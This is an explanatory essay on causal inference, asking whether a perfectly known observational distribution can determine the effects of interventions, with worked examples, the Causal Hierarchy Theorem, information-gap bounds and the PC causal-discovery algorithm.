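# Can unlimited observation replace intervention? What causal calculus adds to observed correlation

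## Seeing, setting and the question of unlimited data

Causal inference is the study of how to predict what an action would bring about, often from records of situations in which nobody deliberately took that action. Statisticians, economists, epidemiologists, computer scientists and philosophers have all contributed to it, and it is best known for the slogan that correlation does not imply causation. Small samples and sloppy surveys are one reason for caution, but a question remains even without them. If someone knew exactly how often every combination of measured values occurs, would they also know what happens when somebody sets one of the variables by force? If not, a second question is whether the mathematics of causal graphs and interventions, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have developed since the 1990s, supplies the missing part or only gives a tidier way to write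 down what the investigator already had to assume.

The joint distribution of several variables gives how often each combination of their values occurs. When it covers every measured variable and nobody interferes with the system, it is the observational distribution. Conditional probabilities can be calculated from this distribution. P(A | B), the probability of A given B, is the probability that both occur divided by the probability that B occurs. It describes a subgroup. In the textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024), for example, the probability of death given a treatment is the proportion who died among the people who happened to receive it. Comparing the treated with the untreated therefore compares two different groups of people, whereas a causal effect compares the same population under two policies, treating everyone and treating no one. At most one of those policies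 is ever carried out.

### A drug that looks harmful

Take a disease that is severe in half of patients and mild in the other half. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and to 20% of the mild ones. Among mild patients the recovery rate is 0.9 with the drug and 0.8 without it. Among severe patients it is 0.5 with the drug and 0.4 without. For 1,000 such patients the counts come out like this:

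| Group | Patients | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, took the drug | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Mild, no drug | 400 | 320 | 0.8 |
| Severe, took the drug | 400 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Severe, no drug | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |

Within each level of severity, the drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points. But it looks harmful when severity is ignored, because 290 of the 500 takers recovered (58%), compared with 360 of the 500 non-takers (72%). Takers do worse as a group because 80% of them are severe cases, compared with 20% of non-takers.

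If everyone gets the drug, half the population is still severe, so the recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. If no one gets it, the rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. (Under the doctors' current practice, with half of all patients on the drug, it is 0.65.) So the drug raises recovery by 0.10, although the raw comparison suggested that it lowers recovery by 0.14.

That second calculation leaned on something outside the table. It took for granted that severity comes before the prescription, and that nothing else drives both the prescription and the recovery. A structural causal model puts such commitments in writing. It is a list of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable as a function of its direct causes and of noise. For the drug it could read:

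- Severity = 1 if U₁ < 0.5, otherwise 0
- Drug = 1 if U₂ < 0.2 + 0.6 × Severity, otherwise 0
- Recovery = 1 if U₃ < 0.8 − 0.4 × Severity + 0.1 × Drug, otherwise 0

Each U is an independent random number between 0 and 1 and stands for everything the model leaves out. Running the three lines many times reproduces the proportions in the table. The model's causal graph is a diagram without cycles whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. Here they run from severity to drug, from severity to recovery and from drug to recovery. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out, the graph contains strictly less information than the equations, since it records which variables depend on which but not the form of the dependence. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it assumes that the influence is zero, while drawing an arrow only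 allows for an influence of some strength, as Pearl (2009) notes in *Causal inference in statistics*.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. In the model, this means replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving the other equations alone. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a gas grill. Normally the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, but a cook could pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match. The flame then changes how well done the meat is, but has no effect on the position of the gas knob. For the drug, do(Drug = 1) replaces the second line with "Drug = 1". Severity stays at one half, and the third line gives a recovery rate of 0.70. This rate is P(recovery | do(Drug = 1)), which ordinary speech tends to merge with P(recovery | Drug = 1), which is 0.58.

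The assumption that an intervention leaves the other equations unchanged can be false. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) give the example of a treatment that changes how patients behave or how they report their outcomes in *Causal Inference*, their review of the field's main frameworks. The equation that determines recovery from severity and drug would then differ between patients whose doctors chose the drug and patients who had it imposed on them, so a model fitted to the first group would mispredict recovery in the second.

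Randomisation is the practical counterpart of the do-operator. A coin flip replaces the doctor's judgment in determining who takes the drug. Each group is then half severe and half mild patients, the takers recover at 0.70 and the non-takers at 0.60, and comparing the two groups gives the causal effect. In the model, only the second equation changes, with the coin replacing severity. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe randomised drug trials and internet companies' product tests as replacing a variable's mechanism with a source of randomness unrelated to anything else in the system.

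Observation can err in either direction, so one cannot correct for it by always marking treatments up or always marking them down. In a model constructed by Bareinboim and colleagues, people who take a drug survive at a rate of 0.74 and people who do not at 0.32. If everyone took the drug, 0.25 would survive, and if no one did, 0.40 would, so the drug lowers survival. The doctors in this model prescribe mostly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop, and resistant people tend to survive anyway. Hernán and Robins give an example in which the error runs the other way, which resembles the table above. Aspirin halves the risk of death, but doctors prefer to prescribe it to people at high risk, so its users die at one and a half times the rate of non-users. They add that a physician who withheld aspirin because of the second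 figure would face a malpractice suit.

### Errors that more data removes, and errors that it does not

The table in the drug example includes the severity of each case. If nobody had recorded severity, it would be a hidden common cause, which is an unmeasured variable that affects two or more measured ones. The table's four rows would then combine into two, with 290 recoveries out of 500 with the drug and 360 out of 500 without it.

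With 1,000 patients, the observed difference of −0.14 has a standard error of about 0.03. With a million patients, the standard error falls to about 0.001, but the estimate stays close to −0.14, while the true effect is +0.10. Larger samples reduce sampling error but do not reduce this bias.

Econometricians gave the distinction between identification and estimation its name. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces it to a 1949 article by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who proposed to reason as if the investigator already knew the probability distribution behind the observations. No finite sample provides that knowledge, so any uncertainty that remains under this assumption is not due to sample size. Estimation means approximating a quantity from limited data, while identification concerns whether even unlimited data would determine it.

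A quantity is identifiable when the available distributions and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, so that only sampling error remains. In Pearl's formal version, any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same observational distribution must agree on the quantity. A single pair that disagrees shows that it is not identifiable. The drug's effect is not identifiable when severity is unrecorded, because two models with different effects fit the same data. In the three-line model above, the drug helps. In the second model, a coin flip decides who takes the drug, severity plays no part, and the drug lowers the chance of recovery from 0.72 to 0.58. Both produce the same two rows of counts, however many patients are observed.

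*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of evidence about how to spend resources on AI systems, gives a lower limit on the error in predicting an intervention's result from observational data alone. It considers two structural causal models in which X and Y have the same bell-shaped joint distribution with correlation ρ, but the mean of Y after an intervention that sets X to x differs by ρx. An estimator that receives only observational samples gives answers with the same distribution under both models. Its worst-case error is smallest when it always answers with the midpoint, which is half the gap away from each correct value. Its worst-case mean squared error is therefore at least (ρx)²/4, whatever the sample size or amount of computing. With ρ = 0.5 and x = 2, for example, this minimum is 0.25.

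More data can make most statistical assumptions harmless, but it may not settle a disagreement about causes. Pearl illustrates this with Bayesian statistics, where the analyst starts from a prior, an initial distribution of belief about the unknown quantities. Analysts with different priors about a recovery rate will usually converge as the data accumulate, but they need not converge if they disagree about whether severity affects prescription and the records omit severity. Hernán and Robins make a similar point with invented records of twenty patients, some of whom received heart transplants. If the treated and the untreated are alike in every risk factor except the one on record, the transplant has no effect on mortality overall. Without that assumption, the same records fit a beneficial transplant or a harmful one, depending on which group had more of the unrecorded risks.

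Even when an investigator has measured everything relevant, leaving no hidden common causes, gaps in the records can leave a causal effect undetermined. Such gaps arise when positivity fails, which is the assumption that every combination of values has some probability of occurring. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026), a tutorial on neural networks that estimate causal effects, gives the example of doctors who may prescribe an intensive treatment only to high-risk patients. If every severe patient in the drug example took the drug, the records would never show the 0.4 recovery rate for untreated severe patients, however long they ran. The recovery rate with everyone treated would still be 0.70, but the rate with no one treated could be anything from 0.40, if no untreated severe patient would recover, to 0.90, if all of them would. The effect of the drug would then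 lie somewhere between −0.20 and +0.30.

Stith and colleagues note that an identifiable quantity may still be impossible to estimate well from a finite dataset. If only one of ten thousand severe patients is untreated, positivity holds, but the data provide almost no information about the recovery rate of the untreated. Identification and estimation problems vary independently enough that Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, built a benchmark around the difference. They generate one artificial world with fixed true effects and change only which variables the estimator is given.

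### Three readings of "unlimited data"

Manski concludes that more data of the same kind cannot fix a failure of identification. Stronger assumptions can alleviate it, and so can a new sampling process that yields a different kind of data. The phrase "unlimited data" is therefore incomplete without a statement of the kind of data and the assumptions that come with it. Writers use the phrase in at least three senses.

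On the strictest reading, the data come from passive observation only, and the investigator knows the observational distribution exactly but has no causal knowledge. Recording severity is then not enough to settle the drug example. Suppose severity was recorded a week after the prescription, and the drug itself raises the share of severe cases from 20% to 80%. All four rows of the table stay the same, but because severity is now an effect of the drug, giving the drug to everyone would lead to a recovery rate of 0.58, against 0.72 if no one took it. The same complete distribution therefore fits both a drug that helps and a drug that harms. In practice, one would check when the nurse filled in the severity column, but that information comes from outside the distribution. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note by Pearl, gives a commercial example. Sales records alone cannot show what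 would happen if a shop doubled its price, because customers may respond to the new price in ways that past sales do not reflect.

A more generous reading gives the investigator the same observed distribution and a causal graph showing which variables directly cause which. If the graph has an arrow from severity to drug, the answer is 0.70, found by averaging the recovery rates of the two severity groups in proportion to their size in the population (statisticians call this adjustment). *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) says that, given observational data and the graph, any reasonable causal question comes down to estimating suitable conditional distributions and then applying do-calculus, three rules that use a causal graph to turn statements about interventions into statements about observed probabilities. But it adds that in most settings the data may leave out relevant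 variables, and the investigator may not fully know the graph. If severity is in the graph but missing from the records, for example, the investigator cannot calculate 0.70 even with the graph. Under this reading, each graph determines whether the observed distribution suffices.

On the most generous reading, unlimited data includes records of interventions. A hospital archive may hold randomised trials alongside routine prescriptions, and a web company's logs may hold thousands of product tests. If somebody has already carried out an intervention on the right population, little inference is needed, because the records already contain, for example, the recovery rate under randomly assigned prescriptions. Predicting the effect of an intervention that nobody has tried still requires theory. *Identification Methods With Arbitrary Interventional Distributions as Inputs* (2020) develops algorithms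 for such cases that start from any collection of observational and experimental distributions and treat passive observation as the "null experiment".

Such records must also include the regime under which each entry arose, such as passive observation or a given intervention. For example, an archive might combine patients whose doctors chose their treatment with an equal number whose treatment was decided by a coin flip, without recording which method was used for whom. In the merged file, the recovery rate is 0.64 among patients who took the drug and 0.66 among those who didn't. The difference of −0.02 matches neither the observational difference of −0.14 nor the causal difference of +0.10, and someone who knew only that the file contained experiments could wrongly conclude that the drug does nothing.

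Much of the disagreement over whether unlimited observation can replace intervention comes from people reading the question differently, so their conflicting answers can all be right. A statistician with passive records in mind says no. An epidemiologist who trusts a particular causal graph says it often can, and an engineer with years of labelled experiments says such questions have been answered from data many times.

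People who interpret the question the same way and accept the same mathematics can still disagree. Pearl argues that causal concepts add something that data cannot supply, because nothing in a distribution determines how that distribution would change under new conditions. Another view is that causal concepts only make assumptions explicit. The statistician Andrew Gelman lends this view support when he remarks, in *Causal inference I recommend the classical approach* (2019), that a causal model is a special case of a predictive model, one whose prediction is conditional on somebody applying a treatment.

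## Proofs that the full observed distribution leaves the effects of interventions open

Pearl claims that nothing in a distribution determines how it would change under new conditions. This is a mathematical claim, and two yes-or-no variables are enough to check it. It holds, although a distribution does rule out some possible changes.

Suppose that X and Y each equal 1 half of the time, and that they agree in 80% of cases. Suppose too that the observer has watched for so long that these proportions are exact:

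| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Among the cases with X = 1, the proportion with Y = 1 is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The observer wants to know how often Y would equal 1 if somebody set X to 1 in every case.

### Three models with the same table

At least three kinds of mechanism could have produced these numbers. In the forward model, X causes Y:

- X = 1 if U₁ < 0.5, otherwise 0
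- Y = 1 if U₂ < 0.2 + 0.6 × X, otherwise 0

The reverse model swaps the two variables, so that a coin flip determines Y, and X equals 1 if U₁ < 0.2 + 0.6 × Y. In the urn model, neither variable affects the other. Instead, they have a hidden common cause, which is an unrecorded draw from an urn of ten balls for each case. Each ball is marked with a value for X and a value for Y. Four balls are marked (1, 1), four (0, 0), one (1, 0) and one (0, 1).

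All three models reproduce the table exactly. Setting X to 1 separates them. In the forward model, the equation for Y now always receives X = 1, so Y equals 1 with probability 0.8. In the reverse model, the intervention deletes the equation for X, and Y remains a fair coin. In the urn model, the intervention overrides the X value on the ball, but Y still comes from the ball, and five of the ten balls have Y = 1. Setting Y instead of X gives a different pattern:

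| Model | Share with Y = 1 after do(X = 1) | Share with X = 1 after do(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward (X causes Y) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Reverse (Y causes X) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Urn (hidden common cause) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If X is regular exercise and Y is good sleep, a programme that got everyone to exercise would raise the share of good sleepers from 50% to 80% in the forward model but leave it at 50% in the other two.

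Measuring a third variable may not reveal the direction of causation. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which Z copies the value of X and Y copies the value of Z, each with occasional errors. A chain that runs the other way, from Y through Z to X, can produce the same distribution over all three variables. If each copy has a 10% error rate, setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 in the forward chain and 0.5 in the backward one. The two graphs are Markov equivalent, which means that they imply the same conditional independences. Here there is only one, between X and Y given Z.

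### What the table rules out

The table still limits what can happen if somebody sets X to 1 for everyone in the population it describes. Half of the people already had X = 1. If forcing X to the value it already had changes nothing, their outcomes stay the same, so 0.4 of the population has Y = 1 and 0.1 has Y = 0. For the other half, the table shows only what happens under X = 0, so anywhere from none to all of them might have Y = 1 under X = 1. The share of the whole population with Y = 1 therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9.

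Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula for two binary variables:

P(X = 1, Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) ≤ 1 − P(X = 1, Y = 0)

Their method sorts the population into eight types by the value X takes naturally and the values Y would take under X = 1 and X = 0. The shares of the types must add up to the observed cells. Linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values of a sum under such constraints, then gives the bounds. They are sharp, meaning no one can narrow them without further assumptions.

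To see why, suppose the four balls in the urn marked (0, 0) carry the extra instruction "if X is 1, Y is 1." These balls have X = 0, so the instruction never applies without an intervention and the table stays the same. But setting X to 1 now yields Y = 1 for nine balls out of ten. We reach the other end of the interval if those four balls carry no extra instruction and the ball marked (0, 1) carries "if X is 1, Y is 0." Then only four balls yield Y = 1. In a larger urn, putting the instructions on only a fraction of these balls gives every value in between.

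The same reasoning puts P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) between 0.1 and 0.6. The effect of X on Y, which is the difference between the two interventional probabilities, is therefore between −0.2 and +0.8. Without any data, the range would be −1 to +1, so knowing the distribution exactly has halved it. For two binary variables, the range is always halved, because the interval for do(X = 1) is as wide as the share of people with X = 0, and the interval for do(X = 0) is as wide as the share with X = 1, so the two widths add up to 1. The interval for the effect also always includes zero, since an urn model can match any table.

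The same formula gives a range of −0.57 to +0.43 for the effect of the drug in the earlier example when severity is unrecorded. That range includes both the true effect of +0.10 and the misleading raw difference of −0.14. Recording severity would not narrow the range without some causal assumption.

An assumption can narrow this range. Tian and Pearl consider monotonicity, which here means that changing X from 0 to 1 never changes Y from 1 to 0 for anyone. The lower bound for do(X = 1) then rises from 0.4 to the overall share with Y = 1, which is 0.5, and the effect lies between 0 and +0.8. Tian and Pearl note that such bounds can also serve as tests. If an experiment found P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.45, either X sometimes prevents Y or the experiment drew on a different population. A result of 0.95 would be incompatible with the table even without monotonicity, so the investigator would have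 to suspect the sampling or the intervention.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of the point for any finite set of variables with finitely many values. They sort questions into three layers: what passive observation shows, what interventions would bring about, and what would have happened to the same individual under a different action (counterfactuals). For a given model, a layer collapses to a lower one if every model that matches it on all the lower-layer answers also matches it on all the higher-layer answers. If interventions collapsed to observations, an investigator could read the effects of every intervention off any model that fits the observed distribution. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that, for almost every structural causal model, no layer collapses to a lower one.

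"Almost any" means that a model picked at random, from any smooth distribution, has probability zero of being one in which some layer collapses. A finite list of numbers between 0 and 1 can encode everything that a model implies at all three layers, so each model corresponds to a point in a space with many dimensions. The points at which some layer collapses have a total volume of zero, much as a line drawn on a square has no area.

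The set of exceptions to the theorem has zero volume, but it is not empty. For example, if X is a coin flip and Y copies it exactly, interventions determine all the counterfactuals. Belonging to a set with zero volume also does not make a model implausible. Models in which an earlier variable has exactly no effect on a later one form such a set, yet researchers assume this absence of effect whenever they leave an arrow out of a graph. The theorem describes the space of possible models and does not show how often real mechanisms are exceptions.

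For the step from observation to intervention, though, the word "almost" is unnecessary, as the first half of the proof shows. Every model has a counterpart with the same observational distribution but different effects of interventions. If some variable in the original model affects another, the counterpart can be an urn model, in which one hidden draw fixes every variable at once in the observed proportions, so intervening on one variable changes no other. If no variable in the original affects another, the counterpart can add an influence that only an intervention triggers.

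Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate such a dormant influence with a treatment X and a recovery Y that look like two independent coin flips. Patients receive the treatment when two hidden coins, U₁ and U₂, match. They recover when U₁ = 1, and also when they are treated while U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1. Without intervention, this second case never occurs, because patients whose coins differ go untreated. Treatment and recovery are therefore uncorrelated, but if everyone is treated, the recovery rate rises from 1/2 to 3/4. So even with unlimited data, a complete lack of correlation does not show that a treatment has no effect.

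The second half of the proof separates counterfactuals from interventions by changing how a few individuals respond while keeping every average the same. Suppose that half of all patients recover, with or without treatment, in every possible trial. In one model, the treatment has no effect on anyone, while in another it saves half of the patients and kills the other half. A treated patient who died would also have died without treatment in the first model, but would have lived in the second. Here collapse is possible in exceptional models, such as the exact copy above, and the word "almost" allows for them.

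Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, state the observational half of the hierarchy theorem as a separate and stronger result. They show that, without assumptions, the observational distribution never determines all the interventional distributions, and that this extends to infinitely many variables under a mild condition. To prove it, they start with an urn-like model for an arbitrary distribution, pick a pair of values of X and Y that sometimes occur together, and change how those cases would respond if X had a different value. The same step moved the answer from 0.5 to 0.9 above. Summaries of the theorem tend to lose the distinction between "almost all" and "all". For example, *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes the gap between observation and intervention as holding for almost all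 models, but it holds for all of them.

For the step from interventions to counterfactuals, Ibeling and Icard replace volume with a notion tied to statistical testing. A hypothesis is verifiable if some series of tests, given ever more data, accepts it with a probability approaching 1 when it is true, while the risk of accepting it falsely stays below a fixed limit. Verifiable hypotheses correspond to open sets, which contain a small neighbourhood around each of their points. The cases in which interventions determine every counterfactual form a meager set, which here contains no such neighbourhood. So even unlimited results from every possible experiment could not verify that one of these cases holds, nor could they verify any assumption strong enough to license arbitrary counterfactual conclusions from experiments.

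It would be a misreading to conclude from all this that observation can never answer a causal question. Bareinboim and colleagues explicitly warn against taking their theorem as a general impossibility result. A layer fails to collapse as soon as a single answer remains open, and other answers may be settled or nearly so. Suppose that 99% of patients already take a drug, and that 90% of all patients both take it and recover. By the formula above, giving it to everyone would produce a recovery rate between 0.90 and 0.91, with no causal graph and no experiment. (What would happen if everyone stopped taking it remains wide open.)

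The theorem also concerns inference without assumptions, but most causal inference makes some. An investigator who knows that X comes before Y and that they have no common cause can rule out the reverse model and the urn model, and conclude that setting X to 1 gives 0.8. Ibeling and Icard see hierarchy theorems as a reason to study what each assumption makes possible.

### How much information is missing

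The hierarchy theorem shows that the observational distribution lacks information about interventions, but not how much. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures the missing information in bits, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. The gap is the length of the shortest program that takes the exact observational distribution and the number of variables, n, and prints the distribution that results from each intervention on a single variable. If one fixed procedure could always compute these distributions from the observational one, the gap would stay constant as n grew.

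In Emadi's simplest example, the variables form a tree. The root is a fair coin flip, and every other variable copies its parent. Whatever the shape of the tree, a passive observer sees all n variables equal to 0 half of the time and all equal to 1 the other half. Setting a variable to 0 sets all its descendants to 0 and leaves the rest unchanged, so intervening on each variable in turn reveals which variables descend from which. This is enough to reconstruct the tree, because the root is the variable from which all the others descend, and the parent of any other variable is its ancestor with the fewest descendants.

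There are n^(n−1) such trees, and each implies different answers about interventions. Fewer than 2^k programs are shorter than k bits, so if N different answers are possible, at least one needs a program of about log₂ N bits. Most of the others need nearly as many, since at most one answer in 2^c can have a program more than c bits shorter (apart from a constant). For trees, the observed distribution therefore leaves out roughly (n − 1) log₂ n bits. That is one bit for two variables, the direction of the arrow, and about 30 bits for ten variables, which allow a billion trees.

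A second construction has a larger gap. It consists of a root and two layers, A and B, of m variables each, so n = 2m + 1. The root is a fair coin, and every variable in A copies it. A variable in B equals 1 exactly when the root and all of that variable's direct causes in A equal 1. Whichever of the m² possible arrows from A to B are present, an observer again sees only all 0s or all 1s. If a variable in A is set to 0, every variable in B with an arrow from it becomes 0, while the others remain fair coins. Specifying the effects of these interventions takes about m² bits, which grows with the square of n. With m = 10, there are 21 variables, 100 possible arrows and about 10³⁰ possible graphs.

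These answers are the two ends of the interval that Tian and Pearl's bounds allow. When two variables always agree and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probability that one equals 0 after somebody sets the other to 0 can be anywhere from 1/2 to 1. In Emadi's graphs it is 1 with the arrow and 1/2 without it. Because the answers are so far apart, the gap remains of order n² even for a program that may err in every distribution, provided each error is below 1/4 in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event).

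Every graph in the two-layer family produces the same observations, so samples of any size carry no information about which graph is the true one. If the graph is picked at random, the mutual information between the graph and the data (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) is exactly zero. A learner who sees only observations cannot get all the intervention answers right with probability above 2^(−m²), the chance of guessing the graph blindly. On a single randomly chosen question about one variable in each layer, the learner's average error is at least 1/4, which it can achieve by always answering 3/4 without looking at the data. Emadi points out that the result does not directly apply when the learner also receives a causal graph or a description of the system, as in CLadder, a benchmark that tests language models on causal questions.

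By contrast, m intervention settings are enough to remove the ambiguity in the two-layer family, with each setting fixing one variable in layer A at 0. No strategy can guarantee success with fewer, even if it fixes several variables at once or chooses each setting based on earlier results, because one setting has at most 2^m possible outcomes and so supplies at most m of the m² missing bits. Emadi counts settings and assumes that each one reveals its resulting distribution exactly, which in general could require many samples but in this family requires very few. Whenever the root is 1, the variables in layer B that show 0 are exactly those with an arrow from the variable fixed at 0. An investigator who knew the two-layer design would need two runs per setting on average, so with m = 10 about twenty runs would identify the arrows from layer A to layer B, which no number of passive observations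 could do.

Even complete knowledge of the effects of interventions can leave counterfactuals undetermined. Emadi takes m pairs of variables in which X is a fair coin and Y is either a second fair coin or that second coin flipped whenever X = 1. No intervention distinguishes the two possibilities, but they differ on whether changing X would have changed Y in a particular case. Interventions therefore leave m bits unknown, one for each pair. In a version where each output may depend on a hidden set of many inputs, the number of unknown bits grows with the square of the number of variables.

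### Which assumptions shrink the gap

Emadi's figures hold for the hardest members of each family and for nearly all members picked at random, but Emadi designed the families to be hard. A scientist who found 21 variables that always agreed would probably suspect the instruments were all measuring the same thing. Only two of the roughly two million combinations of values occur, so positivity fails badly. Faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the graph, also fails, because once any one variable is known, the others are constant and hence independent of each other, whatever arrows connect them.

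The size of the gap also depends on which mechanisms are allowed. When each variable has at most d direct causes, and its equation and noise come from a fixed finite set, Emadi proves that the gap grows no faster than nd log(en/d) + n log n, where e is the constant 2.718… The trees reach this limit when d stays small, and the two-layer graphs reach it when d grows in proportion to n. Without a fixed finite set, the gap has no limit, even for a fixed number of variables. An equation could contain an arbitrary probability q that applies only to a combination of values that never occurs without intervention, like the instructions on the balls. An intervention would expose q, which could take any number of digits to write down.

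A known causal graph makes the largest difference. If there are no hidden common causes and positivity holds, it shrinks the gap to a constant, because the observed distribution then gives each variable's response to every combination of its direct causes. Without positivity, two models can have the same graph and observed distribution but differ in q. With hidden common causes, Emadi constructs m pairs of variables that look like independent coin flips and have the same known graph, but in which setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 1/2 in some pairs and 3/4 in others. Positivity holds because all combinations of values occur equally often, but m bits are still missing, one for each pair.

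When the graph is unknown, positivity and faithfulness together limit the gap to about log₂(n!) bits, again assuming no hidden common causes. Here n! is the number of ways to order the variables from earliest to latest. If the data contain no conditional independences, every order yields a model that fits the data perfectly, and except in special cases each order implies different effects of interventions. Ten variables have about 3.6 million orders, so about 22 bits are missing. The 80% table is the smallest case, with two orders, the forward and the reverse model, and one missing bit.

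Restrictions on the form of the equations can close even this gap. In linear models with Gaussian noise, faithfulness alone leaves up to log₂(n!) bits undetermined. But if all the noise terms also have the same variance, the observed distribution determines a single graph, and the missing information falls to a constant without any intervention.

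## Proofs that observation can fix causal direction under added assumptions

Conditional independences in the data rule out some orderings of the variables and can reveal which way an arrow points. *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models*, a LessWrong essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a house alarm that both burglars and minor earthquakes can set off. In its table of probabilities, the chance of a burglary is about 1.7% with or without an earthquake, so the two are independent. When the alarm goes off, the chance of a burglary rises to about 63%. Learning that there was also an earthquake lowers it to 2%, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. Two independent causes thus become dependent once we know their common effect.

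Other arrangements produce the opposite pattern. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, recessions lead to burglaries, which set off alarms. Recessions and alarms are correlated, but once we know whether there was a burglary, learning of a recession doesn't change the probability of an alarm. The same happens when the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. So if A and C are independent but become dependent once B is known, the natural reading is A → B ← C, which is called a v-structure if no arrow connects A and C.

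### Graphs that imply the same independences

The chain A → B → C gives each combination of values the probability P(a) P(b | a) P(c | b). The reverse chain, A ← B ← C, gives it the probability P(c) P(b | c) P(a | b). By the definition of conditional probability, both expressions equal P(a, b) P(b, c) / P(b), so the two chains can produce the same distributions. The fork A ← B → C can produce the same ones too, which makes the three graphs Markov equivalent.

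*Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) restates a simple test for equivalence that Verma and Pearl found in 1991. Two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same v-structures. By this test, the two chains and the fork are equivalent. The graph A → B ← C has a v-structure that they lack, so it forms its own equivalence class.

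For pure prediction, it does not matter which graph in an equivalence class a modeller chooses. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* that a modeller can use any of these graphs to express independences, but must take care when using one to work out the effects of interventions. More data may not help with the choice. Spirtes and Zhang (2016) note in *Causal discovery and inference* that equivalent graphs, which imply the same independences, have no other observable differences in linear models with Gaussian noise or in unrestricted models of categorical variables.

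### A search procedure and its assumptions

Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines devised a procedure for finding the class, known as the PC algorithm after the first two authors' first names. It cannot simply try every graph, since twenty variables already allow 2.3 × 10⁷² of them. Suppose that a neighbour phones the owner after hearing the alarm, so that there are four variables: burglary, earthquake, alarm and call. The procedure then runs as follows:

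1. Connect every pair of variables with an undirected edge. Here there are six.
2. Delete the edge between any two variables that are independent. This removes the edge between burglary and earthquake.
3. Delete the edge between any two variables that are independent given one of their neighbours in the current graph, then given two neighbours, and so on. Given the alarm, a call says nothing more about burglaries or earthquakes, so two more edges go.
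4. Find each trio in which the outer variables both connect to the middle one but not to each other. If they became independent without conditioning on the middle one, point both arrows at it. This gives burglary → alarm ← earthquake.
5. Orient any remaining edge for which the other direction would create a new v-structure or a cycle. An arrow from call to alarm would form a v-structure with burglary, which step 4 would have found, so the arrow runs from alarm to call.

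Here, observational data on four variables was enough to determine the direction of every arrow. In other examples, some edges remain undirected because the equivalence class contains graphs with each direction. Colombo and Maathuis (2012) explain in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* why step 3 can ignore most sets of variables. Any two variables without an arrow between them are independent given the direct causes of one of them, and those causes are always among its neighbours. An older procedure tested every subset of the other variables, or 262,144 subsets per pair when there are twenty variables.

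The procedure provably finds the right class if it has perfect knowledge of the independences and three assumptions hold. One is the causal Markov condition, which states that each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect. In other words, correlations must have a causal source, though Spirtes and Zhang call this an oversimplification. For example, if graduate schools admit only the most intelligent women but a wider range of men, sex and intelligence will be correlated among graduate students even if they are unrelated in the population. Definitions also create correlations, such as the one between a year's GDP and January's, which is part of the year's total.

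The second assumption is that there are no hidden common causes. Fast Causal Inference, a more elaborate procedure, does not need this assumption and can sometimes detect such causes. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, give an example in which A affects B, D affects C, and something unmeasured affects both B and C. Because A is independent of C, the edge between B and C must have an arrowhead at B. Because D is independent of B, the edge must also have an arrowhead at C. Neither B nor C can therefore cause the other, so they must share a hidden cause. In the alarm example, the same reasoning excludes a hidden common cause of alarm and call, since such a cause would make burglaries and calls dependent given the alarm. But the procedure cannot determine whether burglaries cause alarms or only share a hidden cause with them.

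The third assumption, faithfulness, rules out independence that arises only by coincidence. This is how the procedure can succeed even though an urn model fits any observed distribution. In an urn model of the alarm data, burglaries and earthquakes would be independent only because of a coincidence in the numbers of balls.

### When effects cancel

Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, simulate three equations that violate faithfulness. They could describe a thermostat, with each variable measured as a deviation from its average:

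- Outdoor temperature = N₁
- Heating = −Outdoor temperature + N₂
- Indoor temperature = Outdoor temperature + Heating + N₃

The noise terms are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. Substituting the second equation into the third gives an indoor temperature of N₂ + N₃. Cold weather lowers the indoor temperature directly and raises it through the heating, and the two effects cancel exactly. With 500 observations per run, the PC algorithm returned outdoor → heating ← indoor in all 100 runs. It would do the same with unlimited data, since a model with those arrows has exactly the same distribution:

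- Outdoor temperature = M₁, with variance 1
- Indoor temperature = M₃, with variance 2
- Heating = −Outdoor temperature + 0.5 × Indoor temperature + M₂, where M₂ has variance 0.5

Turning the heating up by one unit raises the indoor temperature by one degree in the true model but has no effect on it in the model the algorithm finds.

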